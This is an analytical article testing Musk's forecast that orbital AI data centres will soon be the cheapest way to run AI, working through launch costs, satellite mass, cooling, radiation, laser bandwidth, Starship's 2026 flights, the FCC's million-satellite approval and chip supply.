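Only the $4,000 entry leaves room for a launch at Falcon 9's price. But Musk is counting on Starship, and with Starship the comparison depends almost entirely on which column is right. Forethought estimates that a Starship used only once would cost SpaceX about $475 per kilogram launched. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt that is $4,750, less than half the cost of the cheapest ground infrastructure in the table, so Musk wouldn't need a reusable rocket if the satellites were cheap to build. At 40 kilograms the same launch costs $19,000 per kilowatt, and he would need a ship that flies about ten times, for which Forethought estimates a cost of $93 per kilogram.

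van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, shows how much depends on accepting Musk's number. He takes 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200, finds that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, and calls that modest next to the $35–60 billion it costs to build a data centre on the ground. At 40 kilograms it would be $8 billion. The $35–60 billion also includes chips, which the orbital operator has to buy too, so the fairer comparison is with Epoch AI's $14 billion.

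Ten kilograms per kilowatt may not be achievable. Van Berkel's own figures for the two newest generations of Starlink satellites work out to 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, and those satellites don't carry racks of AI chips. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips weighs about 1.4 tons and draws 120 kilowatts, which is more than 11 kilograms per kilowatt for the computers alone.

Forethought's most optimistic assumptions are 8.4 kilograms for a stripped-down array, 2.8 for radiators, and about 5.2 for servers at less than half their usual mass. That adds up to just over 16 kilograms before any structure, thrusters or lasers. Musk could get closer to his figure by counting the array's power when new instead of after five years, but that only lowers the total to between 13 and 14. Still, Turyshev's 40 is for a fairly conventional spacecraft, and a company that builds satellites by the thousand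 has good reason to make a lighter one. A figure in the high teens or twenties looks more likely than Musk's or Turyshev's. At that mass, the allowance would be $350 to $600 a kilogram if ground infrastructure costs $10,000.

Build cost is even less certain. Forethought's price for the Starlink-like array works out to $68 a kilogram, a small part of any allowance in the table. Rough outside estimates for complete Starlink satellites are closer to $1,000 a kilogram. If an AI satellite cost that much per kilogram, building it would use up the whole $10,000 even at Musk's mass figure, leaving nothing for launch.

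### Google's $200 a kilogram

The best-known projection of launch prices comes from Google's Suncatcher project, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) concludes that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram or less by the mid-2030s, roughly six years after Musk's deadline.

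The paper extends a trend in which SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Starting from the larger Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 a kilogram and about 400 tons launched, reaching $200 takes nearly ten more doublings. That means launching another 370,000 tons, or around 180 Starship flights a year for ten years at 200 tons each. If SpaceX launched 72% less mass, the price would fall only to $300. According to the paper, the result is very sensitive to the starting point and is a test of what is plausible, not a forecast.

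The date depends entirely on how often Starship flies. Musk said on Cheeky Pint that SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 flights a year, and at that rate launching the extra 370,000 tons would take about ten weeks. Google's study is therefore consistent with Musk's date if SpaceX reaches that launch rate, but it provides no evidence that SpaceX will.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also compare the cost of launch with the cost of electricity. At $200 a kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite costs about $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power, spread over a five-year life. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself, so it doesn't show that orbit breaks even at $200 a kilogram, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it isn't a full economic analysis. It also uses Starlink's 20 kilograms per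 kilowatt. At Turyshev's 40, the launch would cost $1,600 a year, nearly three times Epoch AI's figure for the whole electricity bill.

The same paper shows why it matters whether a launch figure is a cost or a price. It estimates that a launch would cost SpaceX up to $60 a kilogram if the company flew each part of a Starship ten times. But SpaceX may keep as much as 75% of what it charges as profit, and at that margin a rival such as Google would pay $240 a kilogram. SpaceX can use the lower figure for its own satellites if the rocket would otherwise stay on the ground. But if outside customers are waiting to pay $240, every kilogram SpaceX keeps for itself costs it that much in lost sales. Competition from Blue Origin and others could narrow the gap between cost and price.

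### Models of the whole system

Forethought's May 2026 comparison gives the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing, covering everything from chips to replacement satellites. Each total includes $25.6 billion of computer hardware. On the ground, the total is $36.8 billion for a site with its own solar and gas, $37.6 billion on the grid, and $42.5 billion with solar and batteries. In orbit, it is $48.2 billion at a launch cost of $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100, and $30.3 billion at $50.

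At a launch cost of $100, orbit is slightly cheaper than the best case on the ground, and at $50 it is 18% cheaper. But the $50 case also requires servers with less than half their normal mass and a Starship that flies about 25 times, and an 18% saving falls well short of Musk's "by far the cheapest". The launch figures are SpaceX's costs, not what customers would pay. At a 75% margin, a $50 cost would become a $200 price. Forethought expects orbit to become competitive with today's data centres in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, if Starship stays on track.

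Morgan Stanley's analysts seem to expect something similar. According to DoNews' *SpaceX拟建轨道数据中心，计算成本将低于地面设施* (2026), they put SpaceX's orbital computing at $6.50 a year per watt in 2031, against $6.80 for a ground data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with the orbital cost falling to as low as $1.70 by 2040. The source is a short news item written by an AI model, so the numbers need checking against the bank's own report. If they are right, orbit would be 4% cheaper two years after Musk's deadline, compared with chips already on sale when he made the prediction. Cost per watt also doesn't measure how much computing each watt does, so a newer chip in a ground data centre could cost more per watt but less for the same amount of computing.

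The consultancy BCG finds that orbital data centres would today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground. It thinks they could become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on cost.

Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost, excluding chips, at $75 a watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. Launch accounts for most of the difference. Futurum thinks the rising price of Nvidia's systems, which may soon reach $100 a watt, could help the case for orbit. But that higher price applies in orbit too, so it shrinks the $58 difference only as a percentage of the total cost, not in dollars.

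Turyshev has continued the work in a series of papers on launch, replacement costs and nuclear power in orbit. The last of them directly compares orbital computing with ground-based cloud computing. Tomaswick (2026) introduced that paper at the end of November in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*

### Chip life

Patel also pointed out that nobody can service a chip in orbit, so the hardware may lose its value faster. Epoch AI finds that if computer equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost of a gigawatt would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. The extra $4.5 billion is more than seven times the annual electricity bill. On the ground, everything except the servers costs $3.4 billion a year, so an orbital data centre whose chips lasted only three years would cost more than one on the ground even if its satellites and launches were free.

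Musk answers that chips fail mostly when new, and that SpaceX can run them on the ground first to weed out the bad ones. Forethought more cautiously assumes that 9% fail every year, as in one of Meta's clusters on Earth. A technician there can replace a failed chip and keep using the same power and cooling, but in orbit that capacity is wasted, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. Its totals above already include this increase.

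Turyshev calculates a similar penalty. If 10% of satellites fail each year over a five-year mission, each unit of computing costs 27% more than it would with no failures. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the penalty rises to 93%. But most of that increase isn't specific to orbit, because a chip in Memphis goes out of date just as quickly. With the same ageing applied to both, orbit's disadvantage is about 22%. Any time a chip spends waiting for launch would add to that.

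### What an earlier start is worth

All these comparisons assume that a buyer could have either kind of data centre on the same day. If the one on the ground has to wait for electricity, the delay also costs money, and leaving that cost out is unfair to Musk.

Chips lose value while a company waits to turn them on. At Epoch AI's rate of 24% a year, a gigawatt of idle hardware bought for $30 billion loses $7.2 billion in a year, or $7,200 per kilowatt. Avoiding a one-year wait would add $180 per kilogram to the allowance at Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, raising it from $250 to $430. At Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, it would add $720 per kilogram.

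Rental prices suggest that getting computing sooner may be worth even more. In October a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour. Each one uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a kilowatt rented out around the clock brings in about $29,000 a year, more than three times what it costs to provide on the ground. At such prices SpaceX could make money from orbital computing even if it cost considerably more than computing on the ground, as long as it was available sooner.

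As of December 2026, nobody can order a large block of computing in orbit. If that changes before the supply of power on the ground catches up with demand, Musk may be right by one of his two wordings and wrong by the other. Space could be "the most economically compelling place" for customers who can't wait, even though computing on Earth would still cost less for those who can.

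## Whether data centres can run in orbit

The cost estimates for orbit assume that a satellite can run AI chips at full power for years. Patel asked how lasers would replace the almost unlimited bandwidth of cables on the ground, and how the chips would withstand radiation. Musk answered by talking about the shortage of gas turbines. He discussed heat and radiation near the end of the interview, when Patel asked how to design a chip for space, but he never returned to the lasers.

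### Heat

A data centre on the ground sheds its heat into air or water. A satellite can only radiate it away as infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is 1 for an ideal surface and about 0.9 for a good coating.

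Musk said that running 20% hotter in kelvin halves the mass of the radiator. He is right if mass is proportional to area, because the heat radiated per unit area rises with the fourth power of temperature, and 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. But a 20% increase would take a radiator from 40°C (313 kelvin) to 103°C (376 kelvin), and the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow out of them. Forethought reports that modern chips slow themselves down at 83–85°C and puts the practical limit for coolant at 40–60°C. Musk was describing a future chip ("I just design it to run hot"), and today's chips couldn't deliver most of that saving. Halving the radiator mass would also cut the satellite's total mass by only about 16% in Turyshev's example, where radiators make up 12.5 of the 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

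SpaceX has since published a design that can be checked. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) describes the June video in which Musk presented AI1, the company's first AI satellite. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists AI1's computing power as 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reports up to 110 square metres of radiators, with liquid pumped through them.

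The panels can radiate from both faces, and the published figures don't specify whether 110 square metres is the area of one face or of both together. The temperature needed differs by about 60 degrees between the two cases. The table gives the temperature for an ideal surface.

| Heat to radiate | 110 m² in total | Both faces of 110 m² panels (220 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average) | 99°C | 40°C |
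| 150 kW (peak) | 121°C | 58°C |

Only the right-hand column suits today's chips. A real coating and the Earth's infrared glow would add roughly 15 degrees, bringing the radiators to about 55°C at average power and a little over 70°C at peak. That leaves little margin but looks feasible if the peaks are short. The left-hand column can't be ruled out. According to van Berkel, Musk wrote in January that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvin (97°C). At that temperature, 110 square metres of ideal surface radiates 117 kilowatts, close enough to AI1's average to suggest that SpaceX may have calculated the area this way. If it did, the radiators would have to be as hot as the chips, and the design would need either bigger panels or hotter chips.

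The requirement may also have grown. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a retailer's blog post, reports that Musk raised the average to about 160 kilowatts in July. If the same panels radiate from both faces, that would add another 23 degrees.

Critics often point to the International Space Station, whose main cooling system rejects about 70 kilowatts from 422 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware. AI1 would have to radiate 6.6 times as much per square metre. Temperature accounts for a factor of 3.3, since the Station cools its ammonia to around −40°C and a surface at 40°C radiates 3.3 times as much as one at that temperature. Turyshev also allows more radiator area than SpaceX does, at 2,500 square metres per megawatt, or 300 square metres for a satellite with AI1's average power. Musk replies to such doubts that SpaceX already cools more than 10,000 Starlink satellites.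 That experience is relevant, but Google's researchers estimate that a recent Starlink generates only about 28 kilowatts.

Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck, but notes that nobody has flown radiators as light as the ones it assumes. It estimates 175 watts per kilogram for a whole cooling system, compared with 13 for the Station's. Based on carbon-composite panels that NASA has built and tested on the ground, a whole system could reach about 90.

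Weight looks like a harder problem than temperature. SpaceX gives AI1's output as 70 kilowatts per ton, less than the 100 Musk used in the interview. At that ratio, the satellite would weigh 1.7 tons if the figure refers to average power, or 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. An Nvidia rack of similar power weighs about 1.4 tons. On Forethought's most optimistic figures, solar panels and radiators for 120 kilowatts would weigh another 1.3 tons, so SpaceX would have to cut the computers to about half their usual weight or less.

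### Radiation

Musk said radiation mostly causes random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. He said a few flips don't matter in a model with trillions of parameters, but that ordinary programs are much more sensitive to them.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and its host computer in a proton beam at a cyclotron in Davis, California, before Google launched any such hardware. They ran memory tests, computing tests and a working transformer model on the chip at full power. They estimated that a chip in the intended orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

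Permanent radiation damage looks manageable. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, though only one chip received that much.

Temporary errors were more common. The transformer produced a wrong result without any warning about once every 17 rad, which works out to nine times a year per chip in orbit. Google puts that at around one in three million answers, if the chip gives one answer a second, and considers it probably acceptable for inference. The memory also suffered an error that its built-in correction couldn't fix about once every 44 rad, or 3.4 times a year. (Forethought's estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 a year is far lower than this test implies.)

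Musk's argument is strongest for the stored parameters, which an operator can reload from a clean copy. But most of the silent errors came from the chip's logic and its small on-chip memory, where a flipped bit can corrupt a calculation in progress. The uncorrectable memory errors stopped the test program. The host computer, which runs the ordinary software that Musk agrees is sensitive, would crash about every year and a half.

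For one satellite serving users, these errors are a nuisance. Training is different because all the chips work on one calculation. A gigawatt cluster of 8,000 satellites with 72 chips each would have a silent error about every six seconds and an uncorrectable memory error about every 16 seconds, if its chips had the same error rates as Google's. Software could catch and discard many of the bad results, but Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study. Google's tests used a proton beam, which lacks the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, so the rates in orbit may be higher.

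SpaceX doesn't seem to be relying on the resilience of neural networks alone. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the first satellites will use Nvidia's chips and that later ones are expected to carry radiation-hardened chips from TeraFab. Van Berkel considers hardening impractical for orbital AI because it reduces performance and hardened chips lag several generations behind.

### Chips that nobody can replace

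Musk's answer on repairs was to weed out faulty chips on the ground. He gave no failure rate, saying only that the remaining chips are "quite reliable".

The best-known public figures come from a Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which had 419 failures in 54 days. That is one failure every three hours, or 17 per 100 chips per year. Forethought's 9% is consistent with this if about half the failures were in the chips or their memory and the rest were in cables, other hardware or software. At 9% a year, a satellite with 72 chips would lose six or seven in its first year and 27 (38%) over five years, but its average loss of computing power over the five years would be only about 20%.

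Musk's answer could reduce that loss, because Meta's figure probably includes some early failures. If testing on the ground halved the failure rate, the satellite would lose 21% of its chips over five years instead of 38%. But testing before launch can't find damage caused by the launch. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) describes about ten minutes of intense vibration and acceleration of up to ten times gravity. Google proposes sending spare chips, which keeps the satellite working, but the spares add weight and sit idle until other chips fail.

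### Why training needs fast links

A company training a large model splits the work among thousands of racks. Usually, each rack or small group of racks holds a full copy of the model, processes a different part of the data, and calculates how the parameters should change. All the racks then average their changes before the next step so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, this means moving terabytes of data at every step, and the chips sit idle if the network is slow.

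Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each carrying about one rack's worth of computing. He measures how much data can cross the network per second when half the machines send to the other half. Every rack on the ground has dozens of fast cables to shared switches. He assumes that lasers link each satellite to its nearest neighbours at 100 gigabits a second, the speed Starlink's lasers reach.

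| Network | Data across the middle | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 racks on the ground | 28,800 terabytes a second | 4 microseconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes a second | 600 microseconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 terabytes a second | 1,800 microseconds |

The cube has nearly 3,000 times less bandwidth than the ground network and the grid nearly 13,000 times less. Training wouldn't slow down by that much, because the ground network has more bandwidth than training needs. On van Berkel's assumptions, full-speed training needs about 4,000 terabytes a second, so the cube would be 400 times too slow and the grid about 1,800 times.

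Van Berkel may be too pessimistic about the size of each training step. He assumes one million tokens, which is only 125 per rack. Meta used up to 16 million tokens a step for its largest Llama 3 model, and in van Berkel's formula the bandwidth needed is inversely proportional to the step size. With 16 million tokens, the cube would be 25 times too slow. It would still not be commercially viable, but faster lasers could close a gap of that size.

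Google proposes links of 10 terabits a second, 100 times faster than Starlink's. The cube could then carry 1,000 terabytes a second, a quarter of what van Berkel's version of training needs and four times what the larger steps need. Bandwidth might then stop being the main obstacle, though the delays would remain. Google has sent 800 gigabits a second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench. Links this fast need far more light at the receiver than Starlink's do, so the satellites have to fly close together. Google's example cluster has 81 satellites, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. A gigawatt would need about 100 times as many, all holding formation and keeping their lasers on target.

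There are two other ways round the problem. The startup Starcloud wants to dock computing modules of about 40 megawatts to a single large station, so that cables can connect them, but nobody has assembled such a station in space. Developers can also exchange updates less often during training. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps at a time. Van Berkel doesn't consider that method and sees no obvious alternative to the usual averaging. He concludes that competitive training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two to three years and that even ten years looks optimistic. His shorter estimate is convincing, since nobody has flown the lasers, let alone thousands of satellites in formation, but the longer one depends much more on his assumptions.

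### How far inference solves the problem

Asked whether SpaceX's orbital computing would be mostly for inference, Musk said, "Most AI will be inference." If so, most of the work can avoid the network problem, because a single satellite can handle each request alone if the model fits on board. The model should fit, since a rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory and a trillion parameters take up one or two. Van Berkel thinks inference on single satellites looks promising, and Forethought calls it a natural fit. Sending text down is also easy, because a satellite producing a million tokens a second would need to send only a few megabytes a second. Video would need far more.

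SpaceX has designed AI1 for this kind of work. Its page describes "localized compute", with lasers sending the results to Earth through Starlink, and doesn't mention training across satellites.

Musk also said that inference already makes up most of training. He was probably thinking of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes huge numbers of attempts. Satellites could generate these attempts while a cluster on the ground updates the model. Sending a new copy of a one-terabyte model to a satellite would take 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is workable if updates are minutes apart.

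That is a good answer to Patel's question about lasers, and better than the answer about turbines. The largest synchronised training runs would still be on the ground and need sites with hundreds of megawatts or more, though moving inference into orbit would free some power for them. If space becomes the cheapest place for inference by 2029, Musk's prediction about "AI" will have come true for inference but not for those training runs.

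### What has flown

Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. According to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), the satellite ran Gemma, one of Google's small open models, and trained a tiny language model on Shakespeare. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

Google launched its own test satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, on 1 October 2026. After engineers had spent about three weeks switching on and checking its systems, they asked the Gemma 4 model on board for a haiku about being a chip in orbit, and the satellite sent one down as it passed over Svalbard. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls the haiku the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. Google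 has not yet announced how often radiation causes errors in orbit, the result that would test its proton-beam figures.

The satellite carries four TPUs but can run only one at a time, on about one kilowatt of power, for about 20 minutes before it has to pause. 新智元 attributes the time limit to heat, while 杨 (2026), in *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句*, attributes it to the solar power supply. Either cause would be unsurprising on a small prototype, and a larger satellite wouldn't necessarily have the same limit. But AI1 is supposed to run continuously at 120 times the power, and SpaceX doesn't expect to deploy it before late 2027.

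If the prototype does well, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test a high-speed laser link between them. A successful test would show that one link works, but van Berkel's cube needs about 24,000 such links working at once.

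## Launches and chips needed for a hundred gigawatts a year

Musk's prediction about cost could come true with only a few gigawatts in orbit. His five-year forecast is for far more, "a few hundred gigawatts per year", with each year's launches adding more AI capacity than all the AI then running on Earth. In Patel's transcript, Musk and the interviewers discuss how many rockets and chips each 100 GW would take.

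### Flights and ships

At Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, 100 GW of hardware would weigh a million tons. Launching that in a year would take 10,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each, or one about every 53 minutes. Musk thought 20 or 30 ships might be enough. He allowed 30 hours per flight because a ship can return to its launch site only when the Earth's rotation brings the site back under its path. At 30 hours per flight, 10,000 flights a year would take about 34 ships.

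His arithmetic is fine, but it depends on his mass figure. The table repeats the calculation for heavier satellites.

| Mass per kilowatt | Tons a year | Flights a year | Time between launches | Ships needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 1 million | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 34 |
| 14 kg (SpaceX's figure for AI1) | 1.4 million | 14,000 | 37 minutes | 49 |
| 20 kg | 2 million | 20,000 | 26 minutes | 68 |
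| 40 kg (Turyshev) | 4 million | 40,000 | 13 minutes | 137 |

Launching "a few hundred gigawatts" a year would roughly triple every figure except the time between launches, which would fall to a third. With Musk's figure for mass, that means 30,000 flights a year, the most he said SpaceX might be preparing for. Launching more AI than there is on Earth could take even more flights. If the power needed by each year's new chips keeps growing 1.9-fold annually, as estimated earlier for 2026, AI on Earth would reach about 800 GW by the end of 2030, though Musk would reply that nobody will be able to power that much.

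A Starship that carried 200 tons would halve the number of flights, and Gene (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* that the next version will be 40% longer. But the orbits with the most sunlight pass nearly over the poles, and a rocket carries less to those orbits because it gets no help from the Earth's rotation. Musk told Patel that a polar orbit isn't essential, because a satellite that goes high enough also starts to escape the Earth's shadow, though reaching that height takes fuel too.

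Patel suggested that space was "really a regulatory play", a way of avoiding permits for solar farms. Launches need permits too. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration raised its limit at Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, from five Starship launches a year to 25. SpaceX also has pads in Florida, but even if every pad launched once a day, 10,000 flights a year would take more than 27 pads.

Reliability matters more at this launch rate. Musk pointed out that airlines fly far more often than once an hour, but airliners almost never crash. Falcon 9, one of the most reliable rockets ever built, has failed about once in every few hundred flights. At that failure rate, 10,000 Starship flights a year would include dozens of failures. Musk said that two boosters had exploded on the test stand and that one of them "obliterated the entire test facility".

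Musk expects fuel to become a problem at around a terawatt a year, and that seems about right. A Starship burns a little over 1,000 tons of methane per flight, so the 10,000 flights needed for 100 GW would use about 1.5% of American natural gas production, and the 100,000 needed for a terawatt would use about 15%. If the hardware weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX would use 15% of production at 250 GW a year, which is within his five-year forecast.

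### Starship's progress in 2026

SpaceX originally planned to build Starship from carbon fibre. Musk said the material cost about 50 times as much as steel, and that his engineers struggled to make even a small barrel section without wrinkles. He switched to stainless steel out of "desperation". Steel looks twice as heavy at room temperature, but at the temperature of liquid methane and oxygen it is about as strong for its weight as carbon fibre. It also withstands more heat, so the ship needs less heat shielding, and Musk says the steel rocket ends up lighter. Welders can also build and modify steel ships outdoors, which may matter more for a company that needs dozens or hundreds of them.

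The heat shield was the largest unsolved problem when Musk spoke. Several ships had landed softly in the ocean, but they had lost many tiles and could not have flown again "without a lot of work". He wants a ship that can land, refill its tanks and take off without anyone inspecting each tile.

SpaceX made quick progress later in the year:

- **22 May, Flight 12.** The first Version 3 Starship lost an engine on each stage during the climb. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* reports that the booster then hit the water at nearly 1,500 kilometres an hour, while the ship survived re-entry and splashed down under control.
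- **24 July, Flight 13.** The booster came down on target but hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).
- **28 September, Flight 14.** Starship reached orbit for the first time. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) puts the flight at three hours.
- **13–14 November, Flight 15.** The launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) says SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it to the sea.

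The tower had caught boosters on three earlier flights. Catching the ship is much harder because it returns from orbit at about 27,000 kilometres an hour. SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (2026) calls the ship the first spacecraft to return from orbit and be caught where it lifted off.

*马斯克爬上星舰找bug* (梦晨, 2026) describes how SpaceX prepared the heat shield for that flight. Engineers added mechanical fasteners where tiles tend to shake loose, redesigned the gaps between tiles, and fitted curved tiles on the nose and the edges of the flaps. Before the ship came down, cameras on three of the satellites it had released photographed the shield. SpaceX had also learned from an earlier ship, Ship 40. *Post-recovery Starship Inspection* (David, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its engineers spent several days examining that ship off Christmas Island and taking samples of its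 shield.

After the catch, Musk climbed over the ship and said it would need only a few weeks of refurbishment before flying again. *Ship 42* (Lausson, 2026) reports that photographs of the ship show a torn-off tile and possible cracks. A few weeks would be much faster than the Space Shuttle, whose 24,000 tiles, nearly all of different shapes, took months to inspect and repair. But it would still be too slow for Musk's plan. A ship that spent a day in orbit and three weeks being refurbished would fly about 17 times a year, so 10,000 flights a year would take some 600 ships instead of 34. Flight 15 lasted 22.5 hours, which would leave 7.5 hours of Musk's 30-hour cycle for landing, loading and refuelling.

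The four flights from May to November were 58 days apart on average, or about six a year. To reach 10,000 a year by February 2031, SpaceX would have to double its rate every five months. Falcon launches rose from 26 in 2020 to about 165 in 2025, doubling a little faster than every two years. SpaceX has to build a new upper stage for every Falcon flight, a limit that a fully reusable Starship would not have. But Starship's launch rate would still have to double four or five times as often as Falcon's did, for more than four years.

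Starship's payloads are growing too. Flights 14 and 15 each released 26 of the newest Starlink satellites, fewer than half of the 60 that SpaceX says one Starship will carry.

### The million satellites

SpaceX applied on 30 January, six days before the interview came out, to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC (2026), the US agency that licenses satellites' radio frequencies, quoted SpaceX's description of the satellites as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. The agency approved the application on 25 November. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

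These are legal minimums, not SpaceX's schedule, and Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the approval doesn't say whether SpaceX must launch all one million. The approval does require SpaceX to report every January and July how many satellites it has deployed and removed, and readers can use those reports to check Musk's five-year forecast.

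A million satellites is also fewer than his forecast needs. An AI1 satellite averages 120 kilowatts, so a million would supply 120 GW. To add 100 GW a year, SpaceX would have to launch about 833,000 annually, which would use up the approval in 14 months. At a few hundred gigawatts a year, it would need more than a million new satellites every year, or much larger ones. SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit.

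In an August post quoted in OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*, Musk promised to launch the first AI satellites in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028". On its website, SpaceX mentions thousands of satellites from a new factory in Bastrop, Texas. Five thousand satellites would supply 0.6 GW, less than Colossus 2 uses today. If the first launch is on time, SpaceX will have less than a year to bring costs down before August 2028, the earlier deadline for Musk's cost prediction.

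SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus it published for investors in May, warning that any failure or delay with Starship would hold back its plans for orbital computing. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers can learn little from a general warning. The Space Review quotes another, more specific sentence: "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." By contrast, SpaceX told investors that Starlink would only cost more without full reusability.

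A single-use Starship would be enough if satellites as light as Musk's were also cheap to build, so SpaceX apparently doesn't expect them to be both light and cheap. The November catch brought full reusability closer, but SpaceX still has to fly the same ship again, and do it cheaply.

### Re-entry pollution and the night sky

If each satellite lasts five years, a constellation of a million would send 200,000 a year back into the atmosphere, or about 550 a day. At 1.7 tons each, that is 340,000 tons a year. José Ferreira and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite burning up leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide particles, which can help destroy ozone. At the same ratio, a million AI1 satellites would leave about 41,000 tons a year. Ferreira's team expected 360 tons a year from the constellations planned at the time.

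The ratio may be wrong for AI1, which could contain less aluminium and more silicon and copper than an ordinary satellite. Nobody has measured what tens of thousands of tons a year would do to the ozone layer. If SpaceX launched a million tons a year, as Musk intends, about the same amount would eventually come back down each year, three times as much as in this estimate.

SpaceX replied to objectors in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that its system would do less environmental harm than building the same computing on Earth. It has a good case on carbon dioxide if the alternative is gas power. Gas plants supplying 100 GW for five years would emit about 1.75 billion tons, while burning the methane for 10,000 Starship flights would emit around 30 million tons, and for 40,000 flights 120 million. These figures exclude manufacturing,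 and solar power on the ground would remove most of the advantage. The carbon comparison also leaves out metal particles in the upper atmosphere, which gas plants don't produce.

Satellites in constant sunlight are a problem for astronomers because they are visible from the ground when the sky is dark. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that SpaceX's would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Alejandro Borlaff and two NASA colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that about 560,000 satellites would also leave streaks on a third of the images from the Hubble Space Telescope and more than 96% of those from three newer or planned space telescopes. SpaceX alone now has permission for nearly twice that many satellites.

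The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, had asked for a review of launches, re-entries, collisions and the effect on astronomy. The FCC ruled that the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. According to the astronomers, no other licensing agency can consider optical astronomy, so no regulator weighed the harm to it before SpaceX got its approval.

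### A hundred million chips

Musk measured chips by the reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. If a chip that size uses a kilowatt, it takes 100 million of them to use 100 GW. A kilowatt per chip seems about right, judging by AI1. Nvidia's system for it has 72 processors, each made from two such chips, so at 120 kilowatts each chip accounts for 0.83 kilowatts, including its share of everything else on board.

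Patel then estimated that this would take "millions of wafers a month", which is about ten times too high. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print chips. A standard one is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 60 complete full-size chips. If every chip worked, 100 million would need 1.7 million wafers a year, or 140,000 a month. If only two-thirds worked, it would be 210,000 a month. Patel may have confused a yearly figure with a monthly one.

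Musk replied that it "could be north of a million or something" and added that the factory would have to make memory too. He is right if memory is included. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or 48 memory chips for each full-size processor chip. About 520 of those memory chips fit on a wafer.

| For 100 GW a year | Wafers a month if every chip works | If two-thirds work |
|---|---|---|
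| Processors | 140,000 | 210,000 |
| Memory | 770,000 | 1.15 million |
| Total | 910,000 | 1.36 million |

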